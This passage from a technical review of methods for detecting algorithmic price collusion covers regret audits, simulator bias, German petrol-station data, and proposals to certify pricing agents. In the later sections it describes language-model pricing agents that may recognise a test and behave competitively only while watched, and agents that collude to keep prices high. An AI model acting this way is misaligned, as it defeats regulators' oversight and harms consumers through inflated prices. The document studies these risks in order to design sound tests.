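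Agents that settle on a single price get much less help. In the three-price duopoly, a seller that always charges 1.473 against a rival doing the same sells 47.1 units and has no true regret. The auditor has to assume that the seller would also have sold 47.1 units at 1.925, for a profit of 43.6 instead of 22.3. Its pessimistic regret is therefore at least 21.3, so it fails the audit despite being perfectly competitive. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can fail competitive sellers, but hold that sellers are responsible for providing the evidence. They also prove that, given enough data, no audit that reliably catches sellers with lasting regret can be more lenient than theirs.

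If a firm has not recorded its agent's probabilities, the auditor can instead use how often the agent chose each price over a window of rounds. This is accurate only if the probabilities change slowly, and nobody has yet designed a way to test that from the prices alone.

### How many rounds the audit needs

The auditor sets a threshold r, and the seller passes if its estimated regret plus an error margin is at most 2r. If each price in use has a probability of at least π, the margin after T rounds is at most

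k · p̄ · (1/π + 1) · √( 2 · ln(2k²/α) / T ).

Here k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, α is the allowed failure probability, and sales are measured per buyer. The published sample size is

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p̄ / r)² · (1/π + 1)².

At this T the margin equals r, but the proof requires a margin of r/2, so the guarantee needs four times as many rounds. Even the published formula gives very large values of T at 95 per cent confidence.

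| Prices | Minimum probability of each | Threshold r (share of highest price) | Rounds by the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 5.1 million |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 128 million |
| 15 | 1% | 5% | 17 billion |
| 15 | 1% | 1% | 418 billion |

A seller that changes its price every 15 minutes would take 146 years to reach 5.1 million rounds. One that draws a new price for every visitor to a busy website could reach that number much sooner, and Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit for such markets. The number of rounds needed grows quickly when some prices are rare, because a sale at a price with a probability of 1 per cent is multiplied by 100 in the estimate. In a simulator, the tester can run a rare price as often as necessary.

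An auditor who assumes more about the market doesn't need random prices. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) assumes a formula for demand and a distribution for sellers' departures from the one-round equilibrium. The auditor estimates those departures from past prices and checks whether they fit the distribution. As with a simulator, a wrong demand formula can produce a wrong verdict.

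### What happens when the auditor does not know costs

Profit depends on cost, which an outside auditor may know only roughly. Both versions of the audit calculate regret for every cost in a plausible range and use the lowest result.

The 2025 paper tests how much this matters with two Q-learning agents that have no memory of past prices, using the market from the private-information example with 19 permitted prices. In most of the 100 runs of a million rounds each, the agents settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, whereas the competitive prices are 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret at its true cost of 0.1 was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006, so the audit would flag it. But at an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was only about 0.003, so it would pass if the auditor considered that cost plausible.

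The same thing can happen in the standard duopoly. For a seller with a cost of about 1.53, the best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is also to charge 1.925. Two sellers at the monopoly price would therefore show no regret if the auditor's range of possible costs extended from the true cost of 1 to 1.53. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring pricing software from outside vendors to log the cost that each seller enters. Otherwise someone has to investigate which costs are reasonable.

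The experiment also leaves out the error margin. The agents picked a random price in only 1 per cent of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the formula gives a margin of about 150 in a market where no seller can earn even 1 per round. With that margin included, the test would have failed every seller, including competitive ones. The experiment is good evidence that the estimate detects high prices when the cost is known, but it does not show that the guaranteed version of the test is practical.

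### The same conduct under a simulator test

Suppose two sellers use grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price. The auditor holds the rival's recorded prices fixed, so undercutting appears to gain 7.42 in every round, and the seller fails the audit. A repeated-game test lets the rival respond to undercutting, so the same pair passes. The table compares the two methods for four kinds of conduct, assuming a discount factor of 0.95, plenty of data and a known cost.

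| Conduct | Regret audit | Repeated-game test |
|---|---|---|
| Both always charge 1.473 | Pass | Pass |
| Both charge 1.473, but the rival copies the last price it saw | Pass | Fail |
| Both always charge 1.925 | Fail | Fail |
| Both charge 1.925 under grim trigger | Fail | Pass |

The audit checks whether a seller's prices were in its immediate interest, given what its rivals charged, while the simulator test checks whether the seller could gain by changing its strategy, after accounting for its rivals' reactions. If a rival copies a seller's prices, for example, the seller would profit by raising its own first, but only the simulator test would detect that missed opportunity. Hartline and colleagues regard equilibria supported by punishment as collusive, and for that reason they are wary of algorithms that minimise policy regret, which takes rivals' reactions into account.

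The audit fails high prices whether or not sellers punish undercutting, so, unlike with a repeated-game test, an authority can interpret a pass without checking the price level. But the audit cannot distinguish collusion from failed learning. Sellers that always charge 1.925 and sellers that use grim trigger produce identical logs until someone undercuts. The random prices that the audit requires would include undercutting, but they would also end a grim trigger arrangement almost immediately. Arrangements with short punishments could survive them.

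The audit has no simulator bias because the buyers and rivals are real, but its result covers only the period in the log. If a firm flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, it passes the audit when the coin picks the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit of observed data can consistently estimate an algorithm's regret averaged over all the ways it might have behaved.

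### High prices without threats

The audit judges one seller at a time, and a seller with no regret can still be part of a market with high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study two sellers with no costs and a buyer who buys from the cheaper one as long as the price is at most 1. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm whose regret vanishes. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner does.

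Suppose the fixed distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.5, and the learner eventually finds it. It then earns 0.25 per round and the other seller earns 0.125, so the buyer pays 0.375 on average. If both sellers competed, the price would be close to zero.

The fixed seller can do better by randomizing its price so that it exceeds p with probability v/p, for every p between v and 1. The learner then earns v at any price in that range, and a small adjustment makes it prefer a price close to 1. The fixed seller undercuts that price with probability 1 − v and earns v · ln(1/v) on average, which is highest when v = 1/e. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average, almost three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found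 the same pattern numerically for up to 200 price levels, although their proof guarantees only a much smaller share of the monopoly price.

If the learner's algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret, the two strategies are also an approximate equilibrium among all possible algorithms. The fixed seller never reacts, so it cannot threaten the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that economists may need a definition of algorithmic collusion that does not depend on threats.

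The example still involves a form of punishment, even though the learner is only pursuing its own profit. The fixed seller often charges far less than it needs to. When the learner's price is close to 1, the fixed seller could earn almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner, but it doesn't because the learner would respond by lowering its own price. The result also relies on a buyer who never leaves without buying, so the figure of 0.74 does not carry over to the standard duopoly.

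Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the fixed seller. Its calibrated regret is about 0.6 per round, because it would have earned almost 1 instead of 0.37 by always charging a single price just below the learner's. This answers the objection if the authority audits every seller. If the fixed seller is exempt, or sets its prices by hand and keeps no suitable log, the learner passes while profiting from the high price. An authority therefore cannot treat the fact that one firm passed as evidence that the market is competitive.

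Even auditing every seller may miss collusion if each seller's records are examined separately. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes auctions in which the highest bid wins and every bid has a random component. Colluding bidders coordinate these components instead of drawing them independently. For example, if two bids are each uniform between 0 and 1, the average winning bid is 2/3 when they are independent but 1/2 when they are always identical. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases.

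This scheme leaves some calibrated regret, but honest bidders whose bids are equally noisy also have regret, and in Xu and colleagues' simulations the scheme never added any beyond that level. An auditor who sets the threshold high enough to pass those honest bidders will therefore pass the colluders too. Xu and colleagues have not proved this in general, and the coupling they found in practice was weak. Among 20 language models, the unexplained parts of two agents' bids had a correlation of 0.053 when the agents used the same model with different prompts, and almost no correlation when they used different models.

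### Deviation tests in procurement auctions

Economists already apply a similar test to real bids. In a procurement auction, firms bid to carry out a contract and the lowest bid wins. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities and 78,000 held by the national government. As in the regret audit, they call a bid competitive if it was the firm's best choice in that auction, given what it knew. Once all the bids are public, anyone can see whether a different bid would have won, so the firms do not need to randomise.

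The records contain surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one. If the gap is wide enough, winners could have bid slightly more and still won. A competitive firm that raised all its bids by 1 per cent would have to win at least about 1 per cent fewer auctions, because otherwise the increase would have been profitable. But many losing bids were only slightly further from the winning bid. In both sets of auctions, cutting a bid by 2 per cent would have more than quadrupled a firm's chance of winning, on average.

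Chassang and colleagues use both deviations because firms' costs are unknown. A low cost can explain why a firm did not raise its bid, since winning was already very profitable, and a high cost can explain why it did not cut its bid. Often no single cost explains both. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, testing only a tiny increase implies that at most 87 per cent of bids were competitive. Adding the 2 per cent cut and a test for tied bids lowers this limit to 40 per cent, assuming firms earn a markup of at least 2.5 per cent. The regret audit also considers higher and lower prices, but it assumes one constant cost for each seller, whereas the auction test allows costs to change from one contract to the next.

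The results fit what investigators found. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms of rigging some of the national auctions. In three of the groups, the gap above the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. The test assumes that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's later costs, which may be wrong for a firm with limited capacity.

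Firms that know how a test works may change their bids just enough to pass. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (2023), Kawai and Nakabayashi used a different test, which assumes that narrow winners and narrow losers look alike under competition. They identified 242 Japanese construction firms that failed it and sent a random subset a letter explaining the test and the result. Afterwards, the test still rejected competition for the other firms but not for those that received the letter. Yet bid levels did not change significantly, and more of the participating firms submitted bids too high to win. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably went on colluding and hid the evidence. A regret audit would be harder to evade this way, because to pass it a seller has to charge prices close to its best reply, or prices that would be its best reply at a higher cost the auditor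 finds plausible.

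## German petrol stations and the gap between simulator and market

A tester can use a simulator to see how rivals would react to a price cut, which a price log cannot show, but the result holds for a real market only as far as the simulator resembles it. German petrol retailing is a good market for judging how close a simulator could come, because economists have a nearly complete record of its prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt.

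### Margins after stations adopted pricing software

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records for the first study of the effect of widespread pricing software on competition in a real market. They had to infer which stations used the software, because petrol retailers and software vendors keep this secret. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each of these measures, they used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

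By this rule, 3,323 of 16,027 stations adopted software between 2016 and 2018. More than half did so in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time trade publications reported that the software had become widely available. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from responding in 64 minutes to 54. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, report in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the final version of the study uses four markers, including responses to oil prices and the weather. It classes about 20 per cent of stations as adopters.

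Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because well-managed stations may be both quicker to adopt software and more profitable. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's head office does not base such decisions on conditions at one station. By this estimate, adoption raised the margin over the wholesale price by 9 per cent in the draft and about 15 per cent in the final version. In the draft, adoption did not significantly change the average margin of stations with no competitor in their postcode.

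The draft's results for postcodes with exactly two stations are the closest to the duopoly experiments. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Postcodes with two stations | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One station adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both adopted | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopted, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
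| Both adopted, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both adopted, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

An increase of 3.2 cents is 38 per cent of the usual margin of about 8.4 cents. The intervals are wide partly because both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes. In the final version, the increase is almost 40 per cent in markets where both or all three stations adopted.

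Assad and colleagues interpret the increase as tacit collusion that the software learned over time. When both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but there was no similar change for price rises. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. If the programs had failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high from the start and then perhaps fallen.

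This is good evidence that software changed how stations compete. It is weaker evidence of collusion in the strict sense, because a competitive station may also follow a price cut. Settling the question would require knowing whether undercutting was profitable, and the records contain no sales data. A station earning 11.5 cents a litre that cut its margin by 1 cent would have to sell nearly 10 per cent more fuel to maintain its profit until its rival followed. Prices alone don't show whether enough drivers would switch.

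### What a simulator of this market has to assume

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated scenarios and flag any that uses a trigger strategy to keep prices high. To test software used at German petrol stations, they would have to fill several gaps in the records.

| Part of the simulator | What the records contain | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
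| Demand | Prices at every station | How many drivers switch stations or wait for a lower price |
| Costs | Regional wholesale prices | What each station actually pays |
| Software | The prices it set | The program, its settings and who uses it |
| Reaction times | How soon one price change followed another | How rivals would react to a cut that nobody has tried |
| Entry | Which stations operated and when | Whether lasting high margins would attract new ones |

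Sources disagree even about which software the stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never operated there. Costs are also uncertain, especially for stations whose owners refine their own fuel. A 1-cent error in the wholesale price would be about an eighth of the usual margin. The main results held when Assad and colleagues dropped markets where the number of stations had changed, so entry probably mattered little over those three years, though it could matter over a longer period.

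*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, shows that if one firm can change its prices faster than its rivals, all firms may charge more in a competitive equilibrium, even without collusion. Assad and colleagues found no such increase when only one station adopted pricing software. Their confidence interval rules out a large effect, but not a rise of up to about 9 per cent.

A simulator that fits the market in one year may not fit it in a later one. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day in early 2024. Sales data from individual stations indicated that drivers had become less likely to fill up during a price dip. A simulator that assumes buyers still behave as they did earlier would therefore overstate how many drivers a short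 price cut attracts.

Since 1 April 2026, German stations have been allowed to raise prices only at noon, though they may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, and diesel margins did not change significantly. The number of price cycles per day, in which prices jump and then gradually fall, dropped from about eight to one. The study had no control group, because the rule applied everywhere at once, and an energy crisis during the study period could also have affected margins.

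Under the noon rule, if a station undercuts its rival at one o'clock and the rival follows an hour later, neither can raise its price again until noon the next day. A brief gain could therefore lead to almost a day of lower profits. A simulator that lets prices rise at any time would miss this. A simulator that includes the rule might soon need revising too, because ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported in September that the hoped-for fall in prices had not happened and that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the federal states, was considering the rule's future.

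### How simulator bias weakens a certificate

Simulator bias is the difference between a seller's expected profit in the simulator, v, and its expected profit in the real market, u, under the same profile. If the two differ by at most β for every profile, a certified ε-equilibrium of the simulator is only guaranteed to be an (ε + 2β)-equilibrium of the real market, because the difference counts twice, as sampling error does. The tolerance ε already includes sampling error. More queries can reduce that error by improving the estimate of v, but they don't reduce β.

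Even a modest bias can make the guarantee useless. In the standard duopoly, a seller gains 7.42 in one round by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. If β is 3.71, or 11 per cent of the monopoly profit, then 2β is also 7.42, so even a certificate with ε = 0 would allow a real gain as large as the one from undercutting.

The worst case occurs when the simulator overstates the profit from staying and understates the profit from deviating. Many errors affect both in the same way. Write b(s) for u(s) − v(s), the error at profile s. If s′ is the profile after one seller deviates from s, then

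real gain = simulated gain + b(s′) − b(s).

An error that is the same for all of a seller's strategies cancels out of the gain from switching between them. Suppose the simulator leaves out a rent of 10 per round. Then β is at least 10, so the bound allows for an error of at least 20 in the gain, even though the simulated gain is correct. The bound can therefore use Δ, the largest error in the gain from any deviation, instead of 2β. An ε-equilibrium of the simulated market is an (ε + Δ)-equilibrium of the real one, and Δ is never more than 2β.

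If the simulator has the wrong unit cost, the error only partly cancels when one profit is subtracted from another, because a seller that undercuts sells more units. At the monopoly price each seller sells 36.5 units, and one that cuts its price to 1.66 sells 62.4. If the real cost is 1.1 instead of 1, the simulator overstates the two profits by 3.65 and 6.24. It therefore overstates the gain from the price cut by 2.59, and the real gain is 4.83 instead of 7.42. A tester who knew only that each profit could be off by up to 6.24 in either direction would have to allow for an error of 12.48 in the gain.

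Mistakes about buyers can do more damage. If the differentiation parameter μ is really 0.5 instead of 0.25, a seller gains only 0.36 by undercutting a rival at 1.925, because fewer buyers switch. The competitive price is also about 1.80 instead of 1.47. A price of 1.925 would appear 31 per cent above the competitive level in the simulator, when the real difference is 7 per cent.

### When real rivals react later

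Errors about how rivals react can reverse the result of a repeated-game test. Suppose two sellers use grim trigger at the monopoly price with a discount factor δ of 0.95. In the simulator, the rival reacts in the next round, so a seller that undercuts earns 41.17 once and 22.30 from then on. In the real market, the rival takes L rounds to react, and the seller earns 41.17 in each of them. Its discounted average profit per round is

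41.17 · (1 − δᴸ) + 22.30 · δᴸ.

If it never undercuts, it earns 33.75 per round.

| Rounds before the rival reacts | Average profit from undercutting | Gain over staying at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.24 | −10.51 |
| 10 | 29.87 | −3.88 |
| 18 | 33.67 | −0.08 |
| 19 | 34.05 | +0.30 |
| 30 | 37.12 | +3.37 |

The simulator correctly finds no regret when the rival reacts after one round. If real rivals take 19 rounds, undercutting is profitable and the profile fails at any tolerance below 0.30, but no number of simulator queries would reveal the mistake.

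The simulator correctly estimates the profit from not undercutting, but understates the profit from undercutting by 10.81. Undercutting therefore loses 10.51 in the simulator but gains 0.30 in the market. Two profiles can both have zero regret in a simulator, yet one may fail after an error of 0.1 and the other only after an error of 10, so a tester should publish how much each rejected deviation loses.

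The opposite mistake makes collusion look like failed learning. If simulated rivals take 19 rounds to react but real ones take one, the tester finds a profitable price cut that would lose money in the market. This could easily happen if the simulator uses reaction times from before stations adopted software, which seems to make them respond faster.

### How long a round lasts

A delay of 19 rounds is hard to interpret until the tester decides how long a round lasts, which also affects the discount factor. If a round is an hour, a discount factor of 0.95 means a seller values profit a day from now at 29 per cent of the same profit today. If 0.95 is instead the factor for a year, undercutting under grim trigger would be profitable only if the rival took more than 18 years to react.

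With realistic discounting, a delay of hours or even weeks would hardly weaken a permanent punishment. The delay matters more when punishment is temporary. Ignoring discounting, a seller gains 7.42 in each round before its rival reacts and loses 11.45 in each round of punishment, so the punishment has to last at least 0.65 times as long as the delay to cancel the gain. A rival that reacts after 54 minutes needs to keep prices low for about 35 minutes, and one that reacts after a week needs to do so for about four and a half days.

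Programmers cannot always choose a more realistic discount factor. According to Frick, a factor very close to 1 makes the values in a Q-learning table extremely large, which causes numerical problems. Yet with half-hour rounds, even a factor of 0.99 compounds to about 10⁻⁷⁷ over a year. This is one reason Frick's agents maximise average profit instead of discounted profit. The discount factor in an agent's code may therefore be a technical compromise, and a tester who copies it may misstate how the firm values future profit.

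The length of a round also determines how long learning takes. If each round lasts an hour, a million rounds take 114 years, and the 50,000 rounds that Frick's faster agents needed take about six. Assad and colleagues consider the delayed rise in margins consistent with the slow learning in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, assuming a round lasts a few minutes. But a station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year. Frick also notes that a round has to be long enough for a new price to affect sales.

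Q-learning from scratch therefore probably doesn't explain why margins rose after about a year. The stations' software may have trained beforehand or learned more efficiently, or the rise may have another cause. A simulator that runs Q-learning until it settles would poorly represent the first few years in such a market.

### Rivals and buyers that differ from the simulated ones

When firms train pricing software separately, it will face rivals it did not meet in training. Eschenbaum and colleagues measured this effect in Q-learning agents in the standard duopoly, with 20 prices and unit costs from 1 to 1.7. They raised product quality along with cost, so the profits available stayed the same. After training, pairs with equal costs had an average Collusion Index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost. When they stopped the agents' learning and matched them with partners from other training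 sessions, average profits fell to about the competitive level. In the standard duopoly, a fall in the index from 0.8 to zero lowers each seller's profit by 9.2 per round.

Letting the frozen agents play for longer did not restore high prices. This seems to be because agents can settle on the same price but respond differently to price cuts. Two strategies that keep prices high together in training may therefore lead to different prices when each faces an agent it did not train with. When the new rival also had a different cost, the index fell by 72 per cent on average, and much of the remaining extra profit went to the lower-cost seller.

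When the agents kept learning, high prices returned, but slowly. This helps explain why Luo and colleagues still found an index of about 0.7 between agents that had not trained together, since their agents learned quickly after meeting. Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that remembered only their own last price. These agents reached high profits at some cost levels and kept them with new partners, though they could not punish a rival's price cut.

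A tester should therefore match agents from separate training sessions, because collusion between agents trained together could disappear when they face other agents in the market. If the agents will keep learning in the market, the tester should also let them learn during the test, since collusion could develop over time.

Simulated buyers are another source of error. In *What Makes a Sale?*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a retail simulator in which language models play both sellers and buyers. Human raters scored the realism and coherence of the purchase decisions between 3.2 and 4.1 out of 5, depending on the model. The simulated buyers also bought less when prices rose, as people generally do. That is a useful check, but an equilibrium test also depends on how much less they buy. Demand falls with price whether μ is 0.25 or 0.5, but the gain from undercutting the monopoly price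 is 7.42 when μ is 0.25 and only 0.36 when μ is 0.5.

Language models can also behave differently from humans when they trade with each other. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded in a double auction, where both sides post offers and a trade happens when two offers meet. Each trader knew only its own limit price, and the competitive price was $2.00. The table shows how far trades typically were from that price, as a percentage of it.

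| Traders | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 |

The human prices moved close to the competitive level within five rounds. Only the smallest model showed a similar pattern, and its prices still ended more than three times as far from that level as the human prices did. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for people. The comparison is limited because the model results are averages of ten runs, while the human figures come from Smith's original experiment. Struski and colleagues add that if models fail to reach competitive prices even in this setting, high prices alone are weaker evidence of collusion.

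A language-model agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A simulated market contains many clues, such as costs that never change and a fixed number of buyers. The agent might then charge competitive prices in the simulator and higher ones in a real market, just as it might if its prompt mentioned monitoring. Further queries would measure its behaviour in the test more precisely but would not show how it behaves in a real market. A firm could profit from this difference, so a tester cannot assume that it will be small or random.

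### Ways to limit the bias

A field experiment measures the real market directly. A station could randomly alternate between its usual price and a lower one, then compare its profits. To estimate the difference to within w with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 · σ / w)²

independent days at each price, where σ is the standard deviation of daily profit. If σ is 20 per cent of the average profit, measuring the gain to within 5 per cent takes 123 days at each price, or about eight months in total. Measuring it to within 1 per cent would take nearly 17 years.

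Comparing the measured gain with the simulated one gives an estimate of the error for that price cut, but does not bound the error for every other deviation. Rivals may also respond differently to a lasting cut than to one that ends the next day. If their reactions carry over from day to day, the days are not independent and the calculation above is too optimistic.

Logged data cost less and cover more situations. The German records can show how quickly stations usually respond to each other, which limits the error in simulated reaction times. If sales were added, the tester could check whether simulated buyers respond to price changes as real ones did. But ordinary records make it hard to tell what a price change caused, since a station may raise its price because it expects more customers. They also can't show how stations would respond to a price cut that no station made, and large cuts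 may be very rare under successful collusion.

The tester can also replay past market data to the agent and compare the prices it chooses with those it charged at the time. For an agent that randomises, this means comparing how often it chooses each price. A large mismatch suggests that the firm has submitted different software, that some of the original input is missing, or that the agent has recognised the test. A match is reassuring only for situations that occurred. Like the regret audit, replay cannot show whether a deviation would be profitable once rivals reacted to it.

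A tester could also check a petrol simulator against a change in regulation by fitting it to data from before April 2026, adding the noon rule, and seeing whether it predicts the change in margins. A simulator that predicted no change for petrol would be off by 5 to 6 cents, which is more than the estimated effect of two stations adopting software. Other events may have caused part of the rise in margins, so a failed prediction would not prove the simulator wrong. The number of daily price changes is an easier target. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first evaluation found six to seven a day under the rule, but a simulator could match that number and still get profits wrong.

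A tester who cannot settle an assumption can still try a range of simulators. For cost, two simulators may be enough. If the strategies do not depend on the assumed cost, the gain from each deviation changes linearly with cost. Regret is the largest of these gains, so over any range of costs it is highest at one of the two ends. Demand has no such general shortcut, because changing μ alters sales by a different amount at each price.

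Covering several assumptions at once requires more simulation runs. Four reaction times and five values of μ make 20 simulators. To check one profile with ten strategies per seller in all of them, at 95 per cent confidence overall and an error of 1 per cent of the profit range, Hoeffding's formula requires about 48,400 runs for each profile simulated. The total is 18.4 million runs, compared with 635,000 for one simulator. If the profile passes in all 20, the result holds whichever of them is right. The certificate offers no guarantee for a market that differs from all 20, for example because a new station opens or drivers start using an app that finds the cheapest petrol.

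## Proposals to certify pricing agents before use

Even if a test proves that two pricing agents keep prices at the monopoly level by punishing undercutting, the firms that use them have done nothing illegal in most countries, because competition law prohibits agreements to keep prices high but not high prices as such. Some researchers therefore want to regulate the software itself, either by banning certain pricing rules or by requiring firms to test an agent before they use it.

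### Why collusion without an agreement is lawful

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) explains the gap in US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read this as a ban on agreements, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds". To prove an agreement, a plaintiff almost always needs evidence that the firms communicated. In the European Union, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition.

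According to Harrington, courts target communication between competitors because a scheme for punishing undercutting exists only in managers' heads. A judge would have to infer the scheme from prices, which rarely show how a rival would have responded to a cut.

If two managers independently buy learning programs that then learn to collude, nobody has communicated and neither manager foresaw the result. Harrington also doubts that the programs themselves could have reached an agreement, because they would have to understand each other's intentions, and thinks courts would be unlikely to accept that they had. Some lawyers reply that a firm can program its software to obey the law. Harrington answers that obeying the law only requires not communicating, since people may lawfully coordinate by watching each other's prices.

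### Harrington's ban on certain pricing rules

A pricing program's strategy can in principle be inspected, unlike a manager's. Harrington therefore proposes banning pricing algorithms with properties that support prices above the competitive level, even if the firms made no agreement. In a market where sellers can choose only two prices, the ban could cover any program whose price depends on the rival's past prices. Sellers could still charge the high price but could not punish a rival for undercutting it. Harrington does not recommend this rule for real markets, where a program may need rivals' prices to estimate demand.

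An authority could look for a banned property by reading a pricing program's code, which Harrington calls static testing. This might work for a Q-learning agent's table but not for a neural network. The alternative is dynamic testing, in which the authority feeds the program selected data and records its prices. It could vary only the rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. Testing 15 rival prices under each of 20 sets of conditions would give 300 combinations. Running a language model 20 times on each would take 6,000 calls, far fewer than the hundreds of millions that an equilibrium certificate can need.

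Dynamic testing is cheap because it measures only how an agent responds to a price cut, not whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable. A competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, so the difficult part is choosing which responses to ban. Harrington suggests finding out by experiment:

1. Run learning algorithms in simulated markets and record which runs end in competitive prices and which in supracompetitive ones.
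2. Look for properties that the pricing rules share in the high-price runs but not in the competitive ones.
3. Forbid the algorithms to use rules with those properties, run them again, and check that high prices become rarer without distorting competitive ones.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn's search for bottlenecks in strategy graphs closely resembles the second step.

Harrington expects the ban to do little harm to efficiency, because a seller can estimate demand and adjust to market conditions without influencing its rivals. Efficiency and influence over rivals are harder to separate when software reacts quickly to the market, because quick reactions also give rivals less time to profit from undercutting. The German petrol stations that adopted software seem to have reacted faster. The ban would also miss agents that charge high prices whatever their rivals do.

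Harrington thinks the ban could rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require proof of an agreement.

### Certifying reasoning agents by their behaviour

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes stricter rules for firms that use reasoning agents, which are language models that write out their thinking before they answer. The law would presume that such a firm intends to collude, and the firm would have to show through tests that its agent does not undermine competition.

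The researchers put two copies of a small open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, into the standard duopoly. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 rounds, and prices started within 0.05 of the competitive level of 1.473. The table shows averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Instruction | Price | Collusion Index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
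| Maximise profit; behaviour will be monitored | 1.619 ± 0.080 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.782 ± 0.075 | 0.61 ± 0.10 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 ± 0.183 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.068 ± 0.209 | 0.01 ± 0.35 |

The warning about monitoring may have had no effect. The difference of 0.16 in the index has an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.39.

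Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised prices but reduced the sellers' profits. When the instruction also defined a cartel, the profit index was almost zero, as it would be under competition, but the price was 40 per cent above the competitive level. An authority that looked only at profit would have approved these agents. Such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so the price increase may be limited to weaker models.

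The position paper treats any profit above the one-round equilibrium as evidence of collusion. Its experiments included no forced price cuts, so they show that prices were high but not that punishment kept them high. The agents' written reasoning did not reliably indicate how they priced, so the researchers want to certify agents by their behaviour.

The researchers do not design a full test, but they set out what it would need. The test markets should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train agents to pass. Agents should compete against copies of themselves as well as rivals known to be collusive or competitive. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the one-round equilibrium. Earning a low profit would not be enough. The certificate would apply to one prompt template, and additional instructions or further training would void it. It might cover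 only one product and region, or it might cover a model in many uses. The researchers worry that an agent could recognise the test and behave differently, and they suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity.

This test measures prices and profits rather than checking for equilibrium, so it takes much less computation. Narrowing the interval around the index from ±0.14 to ±0.05 would take about 150 runs, or 90,000 model calls. Some of the reduction comes from using an ordinary confidence interval, which is a weaker guarantee than a PAC bound, but most comes from not testing deviations. The test cannot distinguish collusion from failed learning, but the distinction is not needed because an agent with high prices fails in either case.

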